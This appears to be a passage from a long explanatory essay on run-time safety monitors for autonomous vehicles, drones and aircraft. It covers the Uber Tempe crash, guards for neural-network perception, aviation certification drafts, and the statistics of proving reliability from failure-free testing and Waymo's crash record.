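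Suppose a drone is flying towards a hill and the only quick way round it crosses the boundary of its permitted airspace. Hitting the hill would destroy the drone, while crossing the boundary over empty fields would at worst break a rule, so the drone crosses. If the boundary protects the approach to an airport, crossing it could endanger an airliner full of people, so losing the drone is the better outcome, even though the two monitors have requested the same two manoeuvres as before. The ranking is therefore only as good as the information about consequences, which somebody has to supply for every place the drone may fly. Because the Moral Compass picks one of the requested manoeuvres, it can also miss one that would avoid both dangers.

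NASA's design also has a second switch for when the sensors or computers deteriorate. It lets the monitors keep working in an emergency with less trustworthy information, whereas Auto GCAS stops protecting the aircraft in that situation. Hook and Skoog name a 115-pound drone as the test aircraft but report no flight results, so their work is better evidence of how to handle conflicts between safety rules than of how often the design makes the right choice.

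### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
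| 5.2 s to 1.5 s | The software changed its classification several times and did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, and the car sounded a warning and began to slow down |
| 0 s | The car hit her at about 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the danger and gave the operator a chance to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the warning and slowed gradually.

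The Uber car could have braked, so a safe fallback existed. At 44 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop. The Uber car was roughly 110 metres from the point of impact when its radar first detected Herzberg, and still about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. By the time the software recognised the danger, it was too late to stop. But braking at 7 m/s² from that moment, without the delay, would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17 mph, if the brakes had responded at once.

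The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, a simpler system that Uber's installation disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber disabled it because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other and because the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one. The investigators reported that Volvo had simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in seventeen and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed its cars so that Volvo's system stayed on.

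That left the operator as the last fallback, and she was looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

Advocates of run-time assurance can fairly say that the Tempe car did not use their method, because no independent monitor had the authority to brake. Critics can reply that the engineers delayed braking for a reason every designer of a monitor will face. The F-16 system also waits, sometimes until the last second or so, but it calculates how long it can wait and acts while its recovery will still work. Uber's system waited for a fixed period, regardless of how little time was left.

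### Missed dangers and needless stops

Waiting for confirmation removes some false alarms but leaves less distance for stopping. At 10 m/s, the robot travels 10 metres during a one-second delay, as far as it needs to brake to a stop. Designers can add that distance to the threshold, but the monitor then has to assess obstacles from further away, where its sensors are less reliable, so more false alarms are likely.

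Suppose a fleet of robots makes a million approaches to possible obstacles, 100 of which involve a real danger. Every missed danger causes a collision. One needless stop in 1,000 also causes a collision, because something is following too closely. The engineers try three settings. The results are invented for this example but plausible.

| Delay for confirmation | Missed dangers | Needless stops | Collisions from both causes |
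|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5,000 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 0.2 s | 4 | 500 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| 1 s | 40 | 20 | 40 + 0.02 ≈ 40 |

The short delay is the safest, although it misses four times as many dangers as having no delay. In an aisle where nothing follows the robots, needless stops cause no collisions, so having no delay is best.

Needless stops can also lead to collisions if warehouse staff get so tired of them that they switch the monitor off. Without a delay, the monitor intervenes 5,099 times, and fewer than 2 per cent of these interventions respond to a real danger. If staff switch it off for a tenth of all approaches, it misses about 11 dangers instead of 1, and the total number of collisions rises from 6 to about 15. This risk is why the F-16 designers ranked non-interference above preventing collisions.

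Other machines need the opposite balance. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, whose doors should almost never close on a person but can sometimes reopen for no reason, because passengers then only lose a few seconds or take the stairs.

### The figures that would settle the dispute

To show how often fallbacks work, operators would need to publish how often each monitor intervened, how many of those interventions were necessary, and how many dangers it missed. A list of saves or a single crash is not enough. Operators should also report how long each monitor was switched off, because no misses are counted against it during that time.

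Missed dangers are the hardest to count, because the monitor records nothing when it fails to detect one. Accidents reveal some of them, and operators could find more by examining near misses and by replaying recorded sensor data through a slower, more thorough program. The figures would also need common definitions. Otherwise they would have the problem NCC Group found in California's takeover counts, which depend partly on what each firm decides to include.

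The rates should be separate for each operating domain. Suppose the robot's monitor misses a danger once in 100,000 approaches in the aisles and once in 1,000 at the loading dock, and 99 per cent of approaches are in the aisles. The overall rate is about 2 in 100,000, which looks reassuring even though the monitor misses dangers a hundred times more often per approach at the dock than in the aisles. If engineers could adjust the monitor until both missed dangers and needless stops were acceptably rare at the dock, the advocates would be right about the dock too. If no setting did this, the robot would need a different fallback there or would have to stay in the aisles.

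## Whether a monitor can rely on machine learning to perceive hazards

A monitor can only act on the dangers it detects. In a warehouse, a laser scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle, which is what the braking robot's monitor needs. On a busy road, a monitor may have to detect a cyclist at dusk or a child between parked cars, and neural networks do this best. The monitor would then depend on the same kind of component it is supposed to check. Some engineers keep machine learning out of the monitor as far as they can, while others try to gather enough evidence about the network to justify relying on it.

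### Guarding a network or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby call these the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, last revised June 2025). They argue mainly for dependability, which means trusting learned components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler systems.

Software whose failure could kill people typically has to fail less than once in a billion demands. Tests alone cannot show that software is this reliable, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how it works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. A guard without machine learning avoids the problem. For example, a conventional navigation system can detect when a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the network is doing. Designers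 can also change the task to suit the guard, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track, where it needs much less perception than on a shared road.

Supporters of assuring the network itself can point out that such guards do little on an ordinary road. Automatic emergency braking, which is fairly simple, deals mainly with collisions straight ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite both a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories and tests in which emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A network that recognises a pedestrian about to step off the kerb lets the car slow down early and gently, while a simple guard brakes hard at the last moment.

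Developers also have methods for collecting evidence about a network, such as AMLAS, and some of the results are encouraging. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Swiss company Daedalean flight-tested a network that guides pilots to a runway. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the network identified runways both in and outside its training data. However, it was a backup for systems such as GPS, and a pilot was on board.

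Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work as good practice but do not think it amounts to assurance. Methods that guarantee robustness to small changes in an image have not scaled to the object detectors in self-driving cars, and a robust network can still be consistently wrong.

Checking the network's decisions with conventional software is not enough either. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the software compares the car's planned path with a representation of the road without the pedestrian, and approves the path.

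### Layers, diversity and very small domains

Because many guards need learned perception and learned perception lacks strong assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby see a range of designs between the two perspectives. They describe eight, including these:

| Design | What engineers can claim |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning with no guard | no strong assurance |
| A conventional check on each planned action, using the network's picture of the surroundings | no strong assurance, because the check inherits the network's mistakes |
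| The same check, with two different learned perception systems contributing to the picture | weak assurance |
| A conventional emergency backup with its own sensing | strong assurance for the hazards it covers, but perhaps too many abrupt stops |
| Two learned perception systems, the check on actions and the emergency backup | strong assurance from the backup, which should have to act less often |

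Nuclear power stations use similar layers. A limitation system keeps the plant within safe bounds so that the shutdown system, which is strongly assured, rarely has to act. In a car, the main network might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A second learned system between them, designed to be cautious, could change lanes early and make the emergency stop unnecessary. The second system is useful even if nobody can assure it strongly, because the safety claim depends on the backup.

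Bloomfield and Rushby reject multiplying the failure rates of two different perception systems to estimate how often both fail together, because there is no feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent. If they were independent, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million. But some situations are hard to interpret, and different systems may fail in the same ones.

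An example with fog shows how large the error might be even when the systems fail independently within each kind of weather. Suppose each system misses 1 in 100,000 hazards in clear air and 1 in 100 in fog, and 1 per cent of hazards occur in fog. Overall, each system misses about 1 in 9,100 hazards. Multiplying the overall rates suggests that both systems miss the same hazard about once in 83 million. But in fog both miss 1 in 10,000, so across all weather both miss about 1 in a million, roughly eighty times as many.

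Treating different conditions separately therefore helps. Bloomfield and Rushby propose micro-ODDs, very small operating domains that each have their own backup guard. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and reduce the car's speed. Each guard would have an easier task and should cause fewer false alarms. However, the car also needs an assured way of recognising which domain it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this feasible but have not demonstrated it.

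### Keeping an aircraft on the runway centreline

Following a painted line is a much easier perception task than finding pedestrians, and researchers have studied it in more detail. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann examine an uncrewed aircraft that rolls along a runway at a constant low speed. A camera on its right wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer.

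They tested the system in a flight simulator, where each run took about three minutes. Their analysis tool, SYSAI, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Using SYSAI, He and Schumann mapped the starting positions and angles from which the aircraft stays within 40 feet of the centreline.

The analysis found that the network, which had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m. By then the aircraft was casting a shadow on the runway in front of the camera, and tracking effectively stopped working. Dirt on the lens also affected performance. One network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while another was less sensitive to dirt but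 performed worse overall.

He and Schumann turned these findings into rules for a run-time monitor called R2U2, which checks 28 rules using signals that it reads once per second. For example:

- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
- The network's estimates must not freeze or jump about.
- If the aircraft is right of the centreline and pointing further right, this must not last longer than a set time, such as ten seconds.
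- If dirt covers an area where the better network fails, the other network takes over.

If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional fallback controller takes over. Including the half hour after 2 p.m. in the permitted period is questionable, because performance has already begun to drop.

The rule about drifting right has a more serious weakness, because it uses the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position. If that estimate put the aircraft on the centreline while it was approaching the edge, the rule would miss the error. The monitor also receives GPS data, but this rule does not use them. He and Schumann measured how well the tracking system works under different conditions, but they do not report how often the monitor missed dangers or raised false alarms.

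An earlier design for the same task does not rely on the network's estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three Collins Aerospace monitors that each work out the aircraft's distance from the centreline, using GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing that looks for the painted line. The system uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence, and commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and leaves time for the estimates to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops.

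In a demonstration, the engineers deliberately trained a network on morning images only and ran it at 4 p.m. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This supports the use of monitors, although Cofer gives no failure rates. The task also suits monitors unusually well, because the centreline is painted on the ground and its position is in a runway database. A monitor that had to detect pedestrians would have no database of their positions to check against.

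### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Collins also included a detector that checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. A typical detector turns each image into a list of numbers, often taken from inside the network, and measures how far they are from the numbers for the training images. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Such a detector could flag an afternoon shadow even if nobody had thought to write a rule about the time of day.

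However, a monitor that flags unfamiliar images can raise false alarms and miss hazards that look familiar. A new poster on the warehouse wall might set off the braking robot's alarm. A glass door might not, because the image looks like an ordinary open corridor.

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of the images that the network would misread dangerously and 1 per cent of the others. The table shows the results for a million images.

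| Share of images misread dangerously | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but problems become rarer while the number of harmless images hardly changes. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Engineers could require several consecutive alarms before the system responds, but a false alarm often persists because successive images are so similar, and waiting would use up stopping distance.

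Collins therefore uses its detector to help decide when the aircraft can resume after a slowdown or halt. A false alarm then only prolongs the delay. Problems are also much more common after an intervention. If the network misreads half of the images at that point, 99 per cent of the detector's alarms are correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the system could also detect mistakes by predicting what its sensors should show next and investigating large prediction errors. If a vehicle that the car has been following for some time suddenly vanishes, the system could infer that an undetected object, such as a white truck against clouds, is blocking the view. It could then change lanes as a precaution. They expect such methods to provide only modest confidence, so their design still needs an emergency backup.

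### Detecting obstacles without recognising them

A road vehicle's monitor may not need to recognise pedestrians. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that a vehicle can avoid a person, a bin or a parked car if it knows which places are occupied. Recognition helps the vehicle predict movement and plan a smoother route, but it isn't needed to avoid a stationary obstacle.

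They looked at four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In each, the software failed to detect an obstacle or disregarded it. One was the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex architecture to perception. A neural network drives the vehicle, while a separate safety layer uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its algorithm separates points on the ground from points on obstacles by their geometry and groups nearby obstacle points together. Nobody has to train it, so Bansal and colleagues could analyse when it is certain to work. Within stated constraints, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

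y ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. An obstacle therefore has to be taller to guarantee detection from further away.

Suppose k is 0.01 and c is 0.1 metres. The safety layer is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high up to 40 metres away, but it is certain to detect a box 20 centimetres high only within 10 metres. If the vehicle starts to brake a tenth of a second after detection and slows at 5 m/s², it can travel at up to 19.5 m/s and still stop before the taller obstacle. For the box, the limit is 9.5 m/s. An engineer can therefore use the formula to derive a speed limit from the limit on perception, and put that speed limit into a safety case. If the network misses an obstacle that the safety layer detects, the vehicle brakes to a full stop.

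But Perception Simplex also stops for obstacles that are not in the way. It has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked beside the vehicle's path.

### Letting the two channels cooperate

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these stops by letting the network and the safety layer exchange information. When the safety layer rejects a planned action, it sends the planner the obstacle's location and requests another plan. If the new plan fails the same safety check, the vehicle brakes. The guarantee still holds because the vehicle carries out only plans that pass this check or the safe braking action.

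The network also sends lane positions to the safety layer, although conventional safety designs usually forbid information to flow in that direction. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to share information with the network only if that information neither feeds into the network's obstacle detection nor results from it. If both obstacle detectors used an image-cleaning program that sometimes erased pedestrians, the same fault could make the network miss a pedestrian and keep the safety layer from catching the mistake. Lane detection results can be shared, in their view, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output.

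They tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked obstacle and no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane | Routes completed past an obstacle beside the lane | Mean time for completed routes |
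|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane information removed most of the needless stops without causing a collision. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, neither protected system completed the route, because each run ended once the vehicle stopped. The network in CARLA could not accept new constraints, so the team tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan, where the vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment combined both kinds of communication.

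The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the vehicle. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road, sensor failures, or hazards that are not obstacles, such as a red light. Using lane information could increase the danger to someone who is crossing. Herzberg crossed neighbouring lanes before she reached the Uber car's lane, and until then Synergistic Simplex would only have released the throttle.

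Lane detection also has to be correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But glare could make the network miss both a pedestrian and the lane markings. Suppose when this happens, the lane error alone causes an accident 10 per cent of the time, the missed pedestrian causes one 90 per cent of the time if nothing intervenes, and the lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. Their formulas then give an accident probability of 91 per cent for the network alone, 10 per cent for Perception Simplex and about 51 per cent for Synergistic Simplex. They call the added overall risk marginal, which is true only if the two errors rarely occur together.

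### Aviation guidance in late 2026

Aviation authorities have not settled on either view, and most of their guidance on learned components is still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on assuring the component itself. For a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) described the evidence it expects, including suitable training data, robustness tests, a link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitoring in service.

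EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and systems that assist people or work with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's September list of recent work includes only the first proposal.

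In June 2026 EASA (2026) also published draft guidance for consultation, which closed on 12 August. The draft covers systems with more autonomy, including ones that operate with no human present. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint US and European industry standard on machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 the two standards organisations developing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

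The US FAA's web page *Technical Discipline* states that assurance of machine-learning systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance. Two research reports published through the FAA in 2026 explore alternatives. One of them, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assesses run-time assurance among other methods and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

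*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) considers a learned system that needs level A assurance. It proposes arguing that the system has a small set of general properties, instead of showing that developers followed prescribed steps. According to the report, the approach needs further work to become robust and practical. It is research and does not give manufacturers an approved route to certification.

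### How often two channels miss the same hazard

The dispute depends largely on how often the guard misses a hazard that the main network has also missed, which none of these studies measured. He and Schumann report no error rates for their monitor, and neither does Cofer. Bansal and colleagues created the network's misses artificially and assumed that the safety layer works within its stated limits, so their experiments show what happens after a miss but not how often the network and the safety layer both fail.

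To measure this, an operator would record both channels on the same hazards and count how many both miss. The channels' own detections would not include a pedestrian whom both overlook, so people would have to label the recordings, or testers would have to place dummies at known positions.

Suppose each channel misses 1 in 10,000 hazards, and the operator collects a million hazards. Each channel then misses about 100. If the misses were independent, the chance of even one shared miss would be about 1 per cent, so finding one would be strong evidence of a common weakness. Finding none would be much weaker evidence of independence. If the guard missed 1 per cent of the hazards that the network misses, the operator would still find no shared miss more than a third of the time, but the combined miss rate would be one in a million instead of the one in 100 million expected under independence.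 Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think that tests can reveal that channels are not independent, or justify modest confidence that they are, but cannot fully validate independence.

The operator should count how often the guard detects pedestrians that the network misses, with separate counts for darkness, rain and fog, and for people who are moving or partly hidden. It should also record the distance at which the guard detects each one, since detecting someone too late to stop is little better than missing them. If a lidar guard detects nearly all the pedestrians that the network misses, early enough to stop and without constant false alarms, engineers need much less evidence about the network. If both miss the same people in heavy rain, the guard adds little protection, and the vehicle should slow down or stay off the road until the rain stops.

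## How much failure-free testing can show

A million hazards without a shared miss is weaker evidence than it sounds, and so is a vehicle's long record without a serious crash. Many engineers still trust such a record more than any proof because it covers the real sensors, brakes, weather and pedestrians, and requires no theory of how a neural network works. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, call performance on the road the gold standard for assessing safety. Sceptics agree that such records are useful but object that nobody can collect a long enough one to assess the rarest and worst failures, especially before the system goes into service.

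### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

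p ≈ 3/n

The failure probability is therefore below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A system with a higher failure probability would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of such test series.

The warehouse robot's safety case had 10,000 failure-free recordings of its perception system, which support a claim of at most 30 failures per 100,000 approaches. The developer wanted to claim at most 10, which requires 30,000 failure-free recordings, or about 47,000 recordings if one contains a failure. For the brakes, the developer wanted to claim at most 1 failure in 100,000 stops, which would require 300,000 failure-free stops instead of the 200 it had. But the brake tests also measured how hard the robot braked, and the weakest stop was well above the required minimum, so an engineer who knows how braking varies can justify a stronger claim than the number of passes alone supports.

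Failure-free testing would take far too long to show the reliability that aviation requires. Bloomfield and Rushby write that all aircraft of one type may together make up to a billion flights, and that regulators do not expect a catastrophic failure in any of them. This requires a rate of about one failure per billion hours. By the 3/n bound, showing that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one system, or 340 years for a thousand systems.

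Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this limit. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software. Running several independently written versions of the software would not avoid the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would also require infeasibly long tests.

According to Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about a one-half chance of surviving another n hours, if nothing else is known about it. More generally, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving another m hours is n/(n + m). The chance of surviving a further period ten times as long as the test is therefore 1 in 11. They also doubted that other evidence, such as a careful development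 process, could justify confidence over periods so much longer than the test.

### Miles needed to match human drivers

Car crashes are much more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, so cars need less failure-free testing than aircraft, but they still need a great deal. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fully autonomous fleet would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

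| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

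The last row assumes that the fleet really is 20 per cent better and that the test has an 80 per cent chance of showing this. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety".

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that those miles must include the same conditions as the miles driven by humans, and in the same proportions, so a million miles on quiet, dry streets would not be sufficient.

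According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), estimates from RAND and two companies used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For example, the formula behind the last row gives about 177 million miles for a fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, which is less than the 275 million needed by a fleet with no deaths. An exact calculation avoids this contradiction, giving about 435 million miles if the fleet has one death and 711 million if it has three.

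### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes by far the largest record for testing these ideas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Because many people never report minor injuries to the police, the company adjusts the human injury figure for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported.

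The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from these counts, assuming the human rates are exact. Waymo uses similar methods to calculate its own intervals.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
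| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The difference in injuries therefore can't be due to chance, but it could be due to a poor comparison. Correcting for unreported injuries changes the result only modestly, since the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent without the correction. The age of the human-driven cars also matters little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent below those of human drivers overall and 90 per cent below those of people driving the newest cars.

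Empty cars are a more serious objection, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined the crash reports that US operators of automated vehicles must file with the federal government. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 14 per cent of driverless crashes with an empty car, 44 per cent of driverless crashes with passengers, and 66 per cent of human-driven crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

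If Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as its occupied ones when they crashed, Jang's figures suggest that it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72 per cent below the number for human drivers. This estimate is rough because the two data sets cover different years and select crashes differently. Waymo also points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

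Jang also reports an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. This is good support from outside the company, although the underlying crash reports come from Waymo. Operators write the descriptions of their own crashes and can leave out important facts. In Jang's data, 18 per cent of crashes in which an airbag deployed had descriptions that mentioned nothing serious enough to suggest a police report. Such omissions affect Waymo's counts less than research based on the descriptions, because the counts rely mainly on separate fields for injuries and airbags.

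The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but its front-to-rear crashes were only 48 per cent below it and made up nearly half of its injury crashes. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, most automated vehicles were hit from behind and few ran into another vehicle. A robot that brakes could be hit the same way by a forklift following too closely.

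*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the same mailing list as Bishop's, criticises comparing driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, because it lacks suitable mileage data for human drivers. The post also argues that a good average can hide concentrated risks, for instance if a system moves danger from one group to another. Waymo's 93 per cent reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is evidence against a general shift of risk onto them, but it would not reveal one type of crossing that the system handles badly.

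### What the record cannot yet show about deaths

Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Of its three crashes with serious injury or death, none, some or all could have been fatal.

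The upper bound on the rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three crashes was fatal, and about 2.9 if all three were. Scanlon and colleagues give the US rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, the bound is only slightly below that rate, and a single fatal crash would raise it above.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo's crash rates count vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues criticise Kalra and Paddock for mixing these units. If two cars collide and one person dies, there is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. A fair comparison needs the same unit and the same kinds of street for both rates.

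As other evidence about deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Together with the low number of serious injuries, this makes a reduction in deaths likely. But a company simulation of past human crashes can't reveal kinds of fatal crash that only an automated vehicle would cause.

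### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/n bound uses only a system's test results. Conservative Bayesian inference also uses engineers' earlier confidence in the system, for instance from a proof and a review of the code. It is conservative because it assumes the least favourable failure rate consistent with that confidence.

Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that the braking robot's monitor has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance that it will fail in the next 10,000 hours depends on how often a fault, if there is one, would cause a failure.

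| A faulty monitor fails on average once in | Chance that it passes the 1,000-hour test | Chance of failure in the next 10,000 hours, given a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 1.9% |
| 4,100 hours | 78% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 0.5% |

A fault that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and one that causes very rare failures probably won't cause any in the next 10,000 hours. The worst case is in between, a fault that causes a failure about every 4,100 hours on average. Whatever the real failure rate, the monitor has at least a 96 per cent chance of running ten times as long as the test without failing. Without the earlier confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts that chance at 9 per cent.

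Most of this improvement comes from the proof and the review. Before any testing, engineers who were 95 per cent sure that there were no faults could predict at least a 95 per cent chance of no failure. If they had been only 50 per cent sure, they could guarantee only about a 60 per cent chance after the same failure-free test. The method is therefore useful when engineers already have strong evidence that there are no faults, but it does little to make up for a lack of such evidence.

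Bloomfield and Rushby use the tenfold gain to justify introducing a system in stages, which they call bootstrapping. A new system might need to run for 100,000 hours in its first year, when only a few copies are in service, and 10,000 hours of testing would support this. Each year of safe operation then supports a longer period with more copies. Philip Koopman, who drafted much of the UL 4600 safety standard, rejects bootstrapping from tests and experience alone but accepts it when it starts from justified confidence. He also objects that it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider bootstrapping ethical as long as the risk is acceptable at every stage.

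This argument works much better for the robot's monitor than for its camera network, because nobody fully understands the network and so engineers can't have much confidence in it before testing.

### Simulating rare failures more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to estimate how often a system fails. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they really occur, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. Falsification also targets dangerous conditions, but it is used only to find a failure, not to estimate the failure rate.

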